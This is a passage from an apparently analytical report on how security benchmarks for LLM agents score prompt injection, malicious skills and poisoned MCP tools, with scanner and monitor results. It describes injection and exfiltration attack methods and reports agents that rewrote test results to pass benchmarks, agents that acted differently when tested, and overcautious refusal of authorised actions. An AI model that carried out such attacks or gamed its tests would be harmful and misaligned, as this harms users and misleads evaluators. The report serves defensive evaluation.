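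The two totals are also a poor basis for comparing the agents because they come from different sets of metrics with different weights. Even metrics with the same name can involve different tests. For "hallucination mitigation", the testers gave OpenClaw tasks with false premises, such as a link to the wrong paper. They gave Hermes malicious instructions disguised in Base64 and hexadecimal code, a test that has little to do with hallucination.

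Hermes's total is nearly four times OpenClaw's, but Hermes scored 0 on indirect injection, where OpenClaw scored 66.7. On skill security, Hermes scored 100 and OpenClaw scored 0. Both results would matter to the invoice company, because its agent reads strangers' documents and runs a third-party skill.

### What one failure costs

When a tester drops metrics as irrelevant, the remaining metrics in that dimension count for more. Sandbox isolation was one of two operational metrics for OpenClaw, so it was worth 11.5 points of the total score. For Hermes, it was one of ten and was worth 2.5 points.

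Testing every metric creates the opposite problem, because a serious failure then barely lowers the score. Basic security has 22 metrics in the full scheme. If they share a 27% weight equally, failing every skill security test lowers an agent's score by 27/22, or about 1.2 points. An agent that was perfect in every other way would score 98.8, although anyone who could get a malicious skill installed could take it over. It could fail 16 of the 22 basic metrics completely and still score just over 80. The score wouldn't reveal these failures, though the condition about defects might.

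Han and colleagues warn that readers may mistake a good score for "absolute security", or apply one version's result to a whole product line. They want anyone who publishes a score to describe what was tested, in what environment and within what limits. That would help a careful reader, but the description wouldn't show which failures the average hides.

Ordinary success rates are weighted too, by the number of cases in each part of the benchmark. AgentDojo originally had 629 cases, 240 of them in its office workspace. *SecOPD* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, uses version 1.2.1, which has 949 cases, 560 of them in the workspace. The workspace's share has risen from 38% to 59%. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 10% of the time in the workspace and 50% of the time elsewhere. Its overall ASR would be 34.7% on the old version and 26.4% on the new one, even though the agent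 is the same.

### The weakest level or a profile

One alternative is to report only the lowest dimension score, which is 0 for OpenClaw and 7.41 for Hermes. This makes sense when an attacker can choose among several routes to the same goal, because blocking one route doesn't help if another is open. It makes less sense when an attack has to get through every level in turn. If the invoice company's payment tool accepts only accounts in the supplier records, and the agent can't edit those records, this theft fails even if the attacker deceives the model. The whole system would still get the model's low score. The model's weakness does matter for other attacks, such as one that emails the supplier list to a stranger.

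The lowest score is also very sensitive to bad luck, especially with many metrics, because each added metric can lower the minimum but cannot raise it. Suppose an agent truly passes 90% of the time on each of 55 metrics, and the tester runs three independent trials of each. There is about a 79% chance that at least one metric will show no more than one pass in three.

One compromise is a harmonic mean, which TAMAS uses to combine safety with performance. It would give Hermes about 21 points, but it still reduces four results to one number, and a 0 in any of them makes the score 0.

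The other option is not to combine the results. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose seven separate measures that a tester can compute from records of an agent's runs, including an unsafe action rate, a "privilege escalation distance" and the time taken to contain an attack. It would be hard to average minutes with percentages, which is probably an advantage. The three outcomes that Baek and colleagues distinguish (a changed response, a changed action and verified harm) could also be reported separately.

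A profile doesn't rank agents and may be less convenient for a busy manager, but the manager can still get a clear answer by setting a limit for each line in advance. The invoice company might require that no test payment reaches an unapproved account, that the agent completes at least 85% of its ordinary work, and that it never sends supplier data outside the company. An agent that misses any of these limits fails, whatever its average. The draft's conditions about defects work this way and are a better basis for a decision than its score, provided somebody defines the defects.

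### Why separate success rates can't be multiplied

Multiplying the results seems more natural when an attack must pass through every level. Suppose the invoice company has three separate results. The invoice agent accepted a false bank account in 60% of model-level tests, the approving agent accepted false details from a colleague in 50% of communication-level tests, and the bank let through 40% of suspicious test payments. The product is 12%, which looks like the chance of a theft.

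Multiplying the three rates would be right only if the three events were independent. Otherwise, even if each rate applies to this attack, the chance that all three happen together could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. There are good reasons to expect dependence in both directions. For example, if the two agents use the same model, wording that fools the first is more likely to fool the second, so the theft rate will be higher than the product.

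The separate rates may also not apply to this attack. If the bank's 40% consisted entirely of payments to accounts it already knew, the true rate for payments to the attacker's new account would be zero. The approving agent's 50% comes from messages a tester wrote, but in the real attack the invoice agent writes the message, which may be more or less convincing.

A correct calculation needs conditional rates:

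$$P(\text{theft}) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

Here $A$ is the invoice agent accepting the account, $B$ is the approving agent approving the payment, and $C$ is the bank releasing it. The tester has to measure $B$ only in runs where $A$ happened, and $C$ only in runs where both $A$ and $B$ happened. *Hidden in Memory* defines its rates for planting, retrieving and using a memory in this way, so they can be multiplied. A tester can't get such rates from three published benchmarks that use different agents and attacks.

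Even if the 12% figure were correct, it would apply to only one invoice. The altered skill stays on the company's disk, so every new invoice is another attempt. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one theft over 20 invoices would be about 92%.

### Testing the whole chain

To get conditional rates, the company has to run the whole attack, and then it can count the thefts directly. Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their case study of Hermes. They found a possible chain in which disguised code gets past the model, several rounds of persuasion follow, the attacker hijacks a tool call, and the agent produces malicious content. Hermes scored 0 at every stage, and they write that finding such weaknesses requires simulating the full chain. The four zeros show that each stage can fail separately, but not that the output of one stage would trigger the next.

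*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) arranges known incidents by date and finds that attacks have grown from simple two-stage exploits into campaigns with up to five stages. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest drawing an attack as a graph, in which each arrow shows how one compromised part leads to the next and what the attacker needs for that step. The tester can also mark the arrows that a defence might block.

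Results from later stages can change how early ones should be interpreted. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) studies attacks in which one attacker occupies several positions in a chain of agents. The injections often succeeded, but later review agents filtered some of them out, so the harm to the final task was smaller than expected from the injection rate. In the data behind *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), 49.66% of attack emails reached the agent but were detected by a defence. Counting these emails as successful attacks would be misleading, but so would treating them as if they had never arrived, because once the agent retrieved them, the company depended entirely on the detector.

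Whole-chain tests need many runs when attacks rarely succeed. If one attack in a hundred gets through the whole chain, 100 runs will often produce only one theft or none. The company can reduce the number of runs by storing the system's state each time the first agent falls for the attack, then starting many runs from those states to test the second agent. The result covers only one chain, so an attack by email would need its own test.

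### What three trials can show

All 54 metric scores in the two case studies are 0, 66.7 or 100. These scores could come from running three test cases for each metric, or from converting a judgement of "fail", "partially pass" or "pass" into a number. The case studies don't give the number of test cases, except for mentioning seven items for one of Hermes's supply chain metrics.

If there were three cases, a score of 100 is weak evidence. An agent with a true pass rate of $p$ passes three independent tests with probability $p^3$, and

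$$p^3 = 0.05 \quad \text{gives} \quad p \approx 0.37$$

At 95% confidence, three passes out of three are consistent with a true pass rate as low as 37%, and two out of three with a rate as low as 14%. At the same confidence, showing that the pass rate is at least 95% takes 59 passes in a row, and showing that it is at least 99% takes 299. Running 59 trials for each of the 55 metrics would take 3,245 runs.

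A total over dozens of metrics is steadier than any one of them because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. The total therefore looks more precise than the individual metrics, but a company needs those metrics to decide what to repair.

A large set of cases can also contain less information than its size suggests. AgentDojo's original 629 cases come from 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. If an agent is especially weak against one goal, that weakness affects every case that uses the goal, so the 629 results aren't independent. A confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. Confidence intervals also don't account for an attacker who looks for cases the tester left out.

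### Graders that count the wrong thing

More trials don't help if the benchmark is wrong about what counts as success. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) examined several popular benchmarks while testing a defence and found faults that changed the results considerably.

The largest correction was in Agent Security Bench (ASB). ASB counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the attacker's tool, but it added that tool to the agent's selection when the agent hadn't chosen it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. If ASB made up a quarter of a combined score, this correction alone would add about 16 points, almost the width of the draft's medium-risk band.

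ASB's measure of useful work was faulty too. It checked only whether the agent had called the expected tools, so an agent that called every available tool, as Llama 70B did, got full marks. An agent that called the attacker's tool at any point got no marks for the user's task, even if it had completed the task.

AgentDojo counted some of its own faults as failures by the agent. Some attacks overwrote information needed for the user's task, such as the amount on a bill, which made the task impossible. One grader checked that a recipient had received exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message and then an extra one failed. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such faults, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%.

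Bhagwatkar and colleagues were promoting their own defence, a second model that rewrites tool results to remove instructions, so they had little reason to defend the existing benchmarks. However, they applied the same criticism to their own results. Their defence stopped every attack in the standard AgentDojo test, but when they tried a sequence of stronger attacks on it in the Slack environment, 30% succeeded.

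The problem also occurs outside security tests. *SecOPD* includes a check of 46 mathematics questions that a model had answered correctly before security training and apparently got wrong afterwards. In 12 cases the answer was right, but the grader failed to extract it or rejected its format. Four were errors of reasoning. In the other 30, the model had drifted to an unrelated problem or hadn't finished its answer. These are also real failures, but they would need a different fix from reasoning errors. Reading a sample of failures by hand is slow, but it can show whether a defence has made a model worse at its tasks or only changed how it writes its answers.

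Programs that check for an exact state or tool call are still common. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), four of the five benchmarks it compares rely mainly on such yes-or-no checks. These checks are hard for an attacker to manipulate with persuasive text, but they can miss a correct result that the designer didn't expect.

### Familiar tasks, cheating and missing records

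A benchmark can also lose value if models saw it during training. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried to rule this out by noting that their models' training data ended before AgentDojo appeared. That argument doesn't apply to newer models. A model that has learned AgentDojo's standard attack message may recognise it without being any better at recognising a new one.

The email study shows how much a detector's score can depend on whether its test data resembles its training data. The detector predicted which attacks would get past a defence, and its F1 score was 0.821 when the training and test emails came from a random split of the same data. The score fell to 0.457 when the detector was trained on the first phase of the data and tested on the second.

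*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, May 2026), a short position paper, describes three weaknesses of security benchmarks. It concerns agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in software, rather than agents that are the target of an attack. Only some of its proposals also apply to tests of agents under attack.

The first weakness is that an agent can attack the benchmark itself. An agent that is good at finding flaws may find it easier to steal the answers than to solve the task. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents rewrote test results through configuration files and achieved 100% exploitation rates on benchmarks including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. They propose:

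- isolating the agent from the answers by technical means, instead of trusting it to behave;
- planting "canaries", random strings that an honest agent would have no reason to read, and distrusting the score if one turns up in its output;
- paying for agents to try to cheat, up to a fixed budget such as $10,000, before relying on the benchmark.

They admit that surviving the budget guarantees nothing. It does at least reveal whether cheating costs less than doing the task.

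The second weakness is that benchmarks go out of date as developers patch the flaws in them and new models train on write-ups published online. Abdelnabi and colleagues want benchmarks to work like a consumer price index, with a set of tasks that changes as the world does. New tasks could come from recent vulnerability reports, live systems or other agents. Live systems are risky to test on and keep changing, so the researchers suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a changing set. Agents that write tests may share the blind spots of the agents that take them, so the test writers should be varied.

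The third weakness is uncertainty during the run. An agent can behave differently each time, find a bug in code it wrote itself, or look up the answer online. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend repeating runs and reporting the worst result, the variation and the number of critical failures as well as the average. They also recommend "introspection", which means recording, from outside the agent's environment, its commands, file access and sources, and checking how it reached its result.

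The paper has no experiments of its own, so the remedies haven't been tested together. The invoice company could easily adopt the canary and the outside record. Stealing answers is a smaller worry when the agent is the target, because it has no answers to find. The corresponding danger, which Baek and colleagues raise, is that the agent notices the test and behaves more carefully than it would at work. Isolating the answers wouldn't solve this.

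Researchers also need detailed records to repeat a test. Baek and colleagues want them to document the model's version and settings, the prompts, the tools and their versions, the permissions, the starting memory and environment, the connections between agents, and the full record of each run. *SecOPD*, for example, reports that its final models could read 32,768 tokens of context in the AgentDojo tests, while the undefended model and an earlier defence could read only 16,384, so readers can consider whether the longer context affected the comparison. The slides give OpenClaw's two totals, 15.53 and 9.09, but no scores for the separate dimensions, so readers can't tell what produced the totals.

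## Supply chain benchmarks: malicious skills, tool servers and packages

A third-party skill goes through six steps. The publisher uploads it, a registry lists it, somebody selects it, the company installs it, the agent uses it, and the publisher updates it. MCP servers and ordinary software packages go through much the same steps. The invoice skill was harmless through the first five steps and became malicious with the update.

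*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent, reviews a skill before listing it. After a publisher uploads the skill or links to its source, three scanners examine it. A language model then gives a verdict based on their findings, the skill's origin and other context. The registry also produces a short document describing the skill. A proposed digital signature, not yet in use, would let users check that nobody has altered the files since the review.

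Testers can measure whether the agent obeys a malicious component, whether a scanner detects the component from its files, and whether a monitor detects it running. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others. An agent that ignores every malicious sentence may still run a malicious script, and a scanner that can detect the script doesn't protect the agent unless someone uses it to scan the script.

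*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents obey malicious skills, and *SkillHarm* adds skills that cause harm later. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests scanners on known malicious skills, while Koc and colleagues compare three scanners across a whole registry. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on tools that contain harmful code.

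| Step | What can go wrong | Tests that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and listing | The registry accepts a malicious component | MalSkillBench, ClawHub Security Signals |
| Selection | The agent prefers a malicious tool to a trusted one | MCP Security Bench |
| Installation | The company adds the component unchecked | None directly, though scanner results apply if the company scans first |
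| Use | The agent obeys harmful instructions | Skill-Inject, SkillHarm, MCPTox |
| Use | The component's own code does harm | ShieldNet, and scripts in Skill-Inject |
| Update | A trusted component changes | SkillHarm, for skills that alter themselves |

The tests of agents and monitors start with the malicious component already in place, so their success rates don't account for how likely a company is to choose it.

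### Skill-Inject: instructions among instructions

Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions in places that should contain only data. This doesn't work for a skill, because the whole file consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow. The defender has to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

Schmotz and colleagues used 23 skills for work such as editing documents, handling payments and managing health records. They wrote 30 "obvious" injections, which no agent should carry out, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. They also wrote 41 "contextual" injections, which are harmless or harmful depending on the company's rules. Combining these with ordinary user tasks gives 76 obvious and 126 contextual cases, or 202 in total.

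Each agent works in an isolated container, using its developer's own harness (Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI). A language model then judges from the agent's answer, the files and a record of its commands whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the injection. Because each developer's models run in a different harness, the results rank combinations of model and harness, not models alone.

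One contextual case uses a skill for making presentations. Among its design tips is an instruction to send a copy of every edited file to "our central server". In some companies this would be a sensible backup, and in others it would be theft. Schmotz and colleagues therefore run each contextual case three ways:

- with no policy, where they consider the right response ambiguous;
- with a policy that authorises the action, where the agent should carry it out;
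- with a policy that forbids it, where carrying it out is a security failure.

The table shows how often agents carried out the injected instruction. A high figure is good only in the last column.

| Model | Obvious harm | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, forbidden | Contextual, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
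| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |

An agent that understood the policies would score near 0% in the fourth column and near 100% in the fifth, but no model comes close to this. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini has the widest gap between the two, at 29.5 points, yet it still carried out 45.3% of the forbidden actions. The models with the lowest attack success rates also refused most of the authorised actions, so their good security scores partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

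Opus 4.5 carried out fewer injections when the policy authorised them than when it forbade them. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the model became more suspicious when the policy matched an odd instruction in the skill. In one run, it did the user's task, refused the extra step and described the company's policy as part of the attack. An attacker might well forge such a policy, but this caution would be a nuisance to a company with a genuine backup rule.

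Haiku's rates may be low because it sometimes failed to follow the skill at all. Without a policy, it completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The paper also reports Haiku's rate for contextual injections without a policy as 41.0% in the text but 8.6% in the detailed results. The case counts don't match either, because the published rates come from 82 obvious and 139 contextual cases, not 76 and 126.

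The policies' wording may account for some of the failures. Both kinds begin by telling the agent that the actions described below are necessary even if they seem ambiguous, which is confusing when the policy is a ban. In the backup example, the ban covers "unapproved destinations" but doesn't specify whether the central server is approved. Clearer policies might widen the gap between the two columns.

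### Where the attacker puts the instruction

Schmotz and colleagues also varied what the attacker controls. Moving the harmful action from the instruction file into a script raised the attack success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual injections and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. In many cases the agent ran the script without reading it. An agent can hardly refuse an instruction it hasn't seen, so this result reflects the harness, which let the script run, as much as the model's judgement.

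Attacks also succeeded more often when attackers added a sentence to the skill's description, which the agent reads at startup. Under a policy forbidding the action, this raised the average attack success rate across three models from 26.1% to 43.7%.

The injection's position in the file also mattered, but changing only the user's task made no significant difference. GPT-5.2 carried out 18.3% of obvious injections in single runs, while 38.9% of injections worked in at least one of five positions. The two figures come from different sets of cases and different judges, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

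The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones resist some attacks much better. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 on a test of indirect prompt injection, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test didn't cover skill files, which an agent has more reason to obey. The improvement may not carry over to them, since in Saban's results, models that resisted every browser attack still followed attacks in skills.

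*SkillHarm* has 879 attack samples across 71 skills. In some, the poisoned skill does harm in the session where the agent first uses it. These attacks succeeded up to 86.3% of the time. In others, the first run looks harmless but changes the skill's own files, and the harm comes when the agent uses the skill again. These succeeded up to 69.3% of the time. Many attacks failed because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file, so those failures are poor evidence that it would have resisted the instructions there.

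### How MalSkillBench gets its malicious skills

A company or registry may want to catch a bad skill before any agent reads it. Schmotz and colleagues tested this by asking models whether they would recommend a skill. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1% of the clean skills and 4.4% of the injected ones, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini recommended 98.5% and 35.3%. Reviewing a file for safety seems easier than noticing the same problem during a task. But Opus recommended none of the injected skills when a policy authorised the action, so it couldn't distinguish an unusual rule from a malicious one here either.

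Guo and colleagues test scanners on a larger scale, using 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumed harmless ones. The malicious skills come from three sources:

- 703 from the wild, mostly found through security reports about ClawHub;
- 3,214 that the researchers generated;
- 27 from the test suites of existing scanners.

To find malicious skills in the wild, the researchers started with names in public reports, looked for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted files from version histories. Two researchers read each skill to confirm that it was malicious. The skills are real attacks, but they vary little. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 86.3% use the same trick, in which the skill claims to need another program and gets the user or agent to install it.

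The researchers therefore generated the rest. They classified attacks by type of harmful behaviour (15 types), by whether the attack is in the code, in the instructions or split between them, and by how the attacker hides it, which gives 108 valid combinations. For each sample, a language model without the usual safety refusals adapted a known attack to fit a real, harmless skill that served as a disguise. The attacks came from 3,026 malicious Python packages and about 21,000 prompt injection texts.

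### What "runtime-verified" means

Guo and colleagues run each generated skill before accepting it. They install it in a container with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and give the agent a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring software records which files, programs and network addresses the agent and its scripts use. A skill passes if a rule detects at least one of its expected behaviours in the records, or if a language model judges with at least 0.7 confidence that one occurred. A skill that fails goes back to the generator with an explanation, up to three times.

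For attacks in code, this is strong evidence. A typical accepted sample left seven matching traces, such as a connection to an address the attack was meant to contact. Attacks in instructions often leave no such trace, so the evidence is usually the judge's reading of the agent's reply. The judge can conclude that the injection changed the agent's behaviour, that the agent noticed and refused it, or that nothing happened. The first two outcomes count as a pass.

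An instruction attack can therefore count as "runtime-verified" even if the agent recognised it and declined. That is reasonable in a test for scanners, because a skill that tries to hijack an agent is malicious even if the attempt fails. But the paper also describes these samples as "triggering their intended behavior", which could suggest that the attacks worked. It reports that 75.8% of instruction attacks passed verification, compared with 94.5% of code attacks. The 75.8% shouldn't be read as an attack success rate, because it can include attacks that the agent declined.

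To check the labels, two researchers examined 300 accepted samples and agreed with every label. This supports the claim that the skills are malicious, though the researchers could see the automatic evidence and may have relied on it.

### How the scanners scored

Guo and colleagues tested nine tools designed to check skills, in a total of twelve configurations. The table shows five of these configurations and gives false positives as a share of the 4,000 harmless skills.

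| Scanner | Method | All malicious skills caught | Wild malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
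| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

Sentry's scanner detects 98.4% of malicious skills but also flags many harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 skills submitted to a registry were malicious, the scanner would, at these rates, catch about 98 of them and flag about 2,300 harmless skills. A reviewer would have to read around 25 flagged skills to find each malicious one. VirusTotal would catch only 22 malicious skills but flag only about 10 harmless ones. A registry with many reviewers might choose Sentry's scanner, while a small company that wants to block skills automatically might prefer VirusTotal, together with other protection.

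The false positive rates may also be inaccurate. The harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub that had passed the registry's screening, which Koc and colleagues say uses VirusTotal as one input. Skills that VirusTotal wrongly flags were therefore less likely to enter the test. Across the whole registry, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that the registry judged clean, far more than the 0.1% in the test. Some of those may be malicious skills that the registry missed, so the true rate could lie between the two figures.

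Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, has a comparatively good balance of detection and false positives. It caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of attacks in instructions, and only 35.8% of skills that put biased or false content into the agent's answers. Guo and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4-mini and Sentry's scanner with Claude Haiku 4.5, so comparing the scanners partly compares their models. A stronger model might improve either scanner.

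Sentry's full mode catches 97.6% of instruction attacks in the results, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. Only the other scanners get much worse on these attacks. Rules do especially badly when an attacker adds only one to three sentences to an otherwise normal skill, as in the invoice case, and Sentry's rules alone caught 5.1% of these.

Guo and colleagues also warn against testing scanners only on wild skills. VirusTotal, for example, caught 99.3% of skills that deliver malware, which dominate the wild set, but only 9.1% of those that steal credentials. Its overall detection rate is therefore more than four times as high on wild skills as on the full benchmark. VirusTotal ranks third at best on wild skills, although Guo and colleagues place it in the top two. Their results by type of behaviour imply that Sentry's full mode caught at least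 648 of the 703 wild skills (92%), a higher rate than VirusTotal's.

The results on skills found in the wild still matter to a company that faces today's attackers, since attackers actually published these skills. The full benchmark is better for showing what a scanner would miss if attackers changed their methods. But it gives roughly equal space to each combination of attacks, while real attackers will use some combinations more than others.

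### Borrowing scanners from elsewhere

Guo and colleagues tested five package scanners and six prompt injection defences on skills. Most either missed nearly all the malicious skills or flagged nearly all skills, including harmless ones. GuardDog, a package scanner from Datadog, caught 15.4% of malicious skills and flagged 49 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% of malicious skills but flagged 3,587 harmless ones. Attention Tracker, a prompt injection detector, flagged every skill.

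Combining package scanners with injection defences didn't help much. If an alarm from either tool is enough to flag a skill, the false positives add up. If both must flag it, false positives can fall to zero, but the pairs then catch at most 5% of malicious skills. Guo and colleagues explain that package scanners check code and injection defences check text, while the sign of a malicious skill is often a mismatch between the two. For example, a command that reads passwords is normal in a skill for managing passwords but suspicious in one for making slides.

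### Three scanners on one registry

Unlike a tester using MalSkillBench, a registry doesn't know which skills are malicious and has to decide what to do when its scanners disagree. Koc and colleagues, of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, measured how often scanners disagreed in a 31 May 2026 snapshot of 67,453 ClawHub skills.

VirusTotal checks the files with about 70 antivirus engines and flagged 5,225 skills. A static analyser looks for risky patterns in code and text, and flagged 4,434. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests are risky. It flagged 32,856 skills, nearly half the registry, but a flag means only that a skill may be risky, not that it is malicious.

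All three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, or 0.69% of the registry. Of the 35,600 skills with any flag, 81.9% had a flag from one scanner only. Koc and colleagues report two measures of agreement for each pair. The first is overlap, the number of skills both scanners flagged divided by the number that at least one of them flagged. The second, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

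$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of skills on which the two scanners give the same result, and $p_e$ is the share expected if they flagged skills independently at their usual rates. VirusTotal and the static analyser agree on 87.4% of skills, but independent scanners would agree on 86.7% because both leave most skills unflagged. Kappa is therefore (0.874 − 0.867)/(1 − 0.867), or about 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

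| Pair | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 6.5% | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 9.4% | 0.045 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 10.4% | 0.082 |

The overlap with SkillSpector is low partly because it flags so many skills. Even if it had flagged every skill that the static analyser did, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. It actually flagged 79% of those skills, and 63% of the ones VirusTotal flagged. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. The scanners do check for different things, but "at most 10.4% overlap" overstates their disagreement.

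SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that the registry labeled suspicious but only 14 of the 206 it labeled malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. Koc and colleagues conclude that malware in bundled files and excessive powers in instructions are separate problems, and that a registry relying on one scanner would miss whatever that scanner can't detect.

That conclusion is sensible, but the figure of 14 out of 206 is odd because SkillSpector flagged 32.7% of the *clean* skills. Koc and colleagues attribute the figure to evidence that SkillSpector doesn't examine. They also count a missing or failed scan as no flag, which may explain some of the gap.

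These results don't show which scanner is right. The verdicts come from a language model (GPT-5.5 in nearly all cases) that has seen the scanners' findings, so they aren't an independent check. For 50 of the 206 malicious verdicts, no scanner had flagged the skill, and the model relied on the skill's origin and other context. Koc and colleagues call the labels a "silver standard" and suggest human review of the disputed skills as the next step.

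Their examples show how hard that review would be. SkillSpector gave a skill for copying meeting notes its maximum risk score of 100 because the skill uses the owner's login, but the skill openly discloses this, and the registry rated it clean. A skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer for controlling a television received a suspicious verdict because it did not clearly disclose that it could also take commands through a chat app.

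### Proofs about skills

Formal analysis is meant to give a guarantee instead of a detection rate. An analyser might prove that no path through a skill's script can open a network connection unless the skill has declared that need. Such a proof would cover every input, including ones no tester thought of. But it would cover only the properties someone specified, and it would hold only as far as the analyser's model of the code matches what the code does.

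Guo and colleagues cite one proposal of this kind, Bhardwaj's *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026). They object that developers have tested each existing detector on a private dataset with its own measures, which makes the results hard to compare. They didn't run Bhardwaj's analyser, so MalSkillBench provides no independent check on it.

A proof about code would not stop the invoice attack, because the update does not change the scripts and the agent is allowed to make payments. To rule out the theft, someone would have to write down the rule about approved accounts, and the payment tool could then enforce that rule without a proof.

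### Tools whose descriptions are honest enough

In MCPTox, the harmful part of a tool is its description, so a careful model can refuse it. A malicious publisher can avoid refusal by writing an accurate description and hiding the harm in the tool's code. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a tool that tells the time. The user asks for the time in Kolkata, the agent calls the tool, and the tool returns the right answer. During the same call, the tool sends dozens of requests to a device on the company's internal network to copy the device's configuration, and the agent never sees them.

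A test that alters only tool descriptions can't cover this attack, because the attack gives the model no instruction to obey or ignore. A model with a perfect MCPTox score would call the time tool just as readily. MCP Security Bench runs its tools, but it too concentrates on what the model reads, such as names, descriptions and results.

Yuan and colleagues built SC-Inject-Bench, the benchmark in the ShieldNet paper, to fill this gap:

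1. They collected working MCP servers and removed those that wouldn't run.
2. They chose 29 attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, keeping only those that produce visible network traffic.
3. A coding agent found where each tool's code does its work and inserted a script that performs one of the techniques, without changing the tool's description or normal output.
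4. Another agent used the tools to answer ordinary requests while the researchers recorded the network traffic.
5. They kept a malicious case only if the agent had called the tool and the traffic contained a marker signal, such as a ping, that the inserted script sends.

The last step matters because inserted code can fail silently, and a benchmark full of broken attacks would make every monitor seem worse than it is. The abstract gives a total of over 10,000 malicious tools, but most are variants of the same ones. The main text describes 984 distinct tools on 109 servers. Combining these with the techniques produces 19,961 combinations, including harmless versions. An appendix instead gives 1,105 tools and 122 servers.

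### What the monitors detected

Yuan and colleagues propose ShieldNet, a monitor that classifies network traffic instead of the agent's conversation. A proxy decrypts the traffic, a program turns it into a list of events, and a small language model trained on about 6,000 examples labels the list as harmless or as one of the attacks.

The paper reports F1 scores, which are misleading here. Safe-NID, an existing intrusion detector, flagged every harmless tool and still got 0.974. If a detector flags everything, its recall is 1 and its precision is the share $m$ of cases that are malicious, so

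$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{1+m} = 0.974 \quad \text{gives} \quad m \approx 0.95$$

About 95% of the test cases are therefore malicious, so a detector that flags every case looks nearly perfect. The third column below shows the share of malicious cases that each detector caught, calculated from the published figures and this 95% share.

| Detector | What it examines | Malicious cases caught | Harmless tools flagged |
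|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP scanner | The server, before use | About 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Invariant Labs' scanner | The server, before use | About 9% | 6.8% |
| Ramparts | The server, before use | About 9% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool inputs and outputs | About 1.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Network traffic | About 73% | 26.7% |
| Safe-NID | Network traffic | 100% | 100% |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | Above 99% | 2.2% |

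GPT-5.2 flagged malicious and harmless tools at almost the same rate when it could see only their inputs and outputs. This is close to the situation in Chu's non-transferability theorem, because the attack changes almost nothing the model could see. When given the traffic, the same model caught most of the attacks but also raised many false alarms.

The three scanners also did little better than chance, but that doesn't show that all scanners would. An inserted script is visible in the source code, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test AI-Infra-Guard, which reads source code.

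### How much to trust the monitor's score

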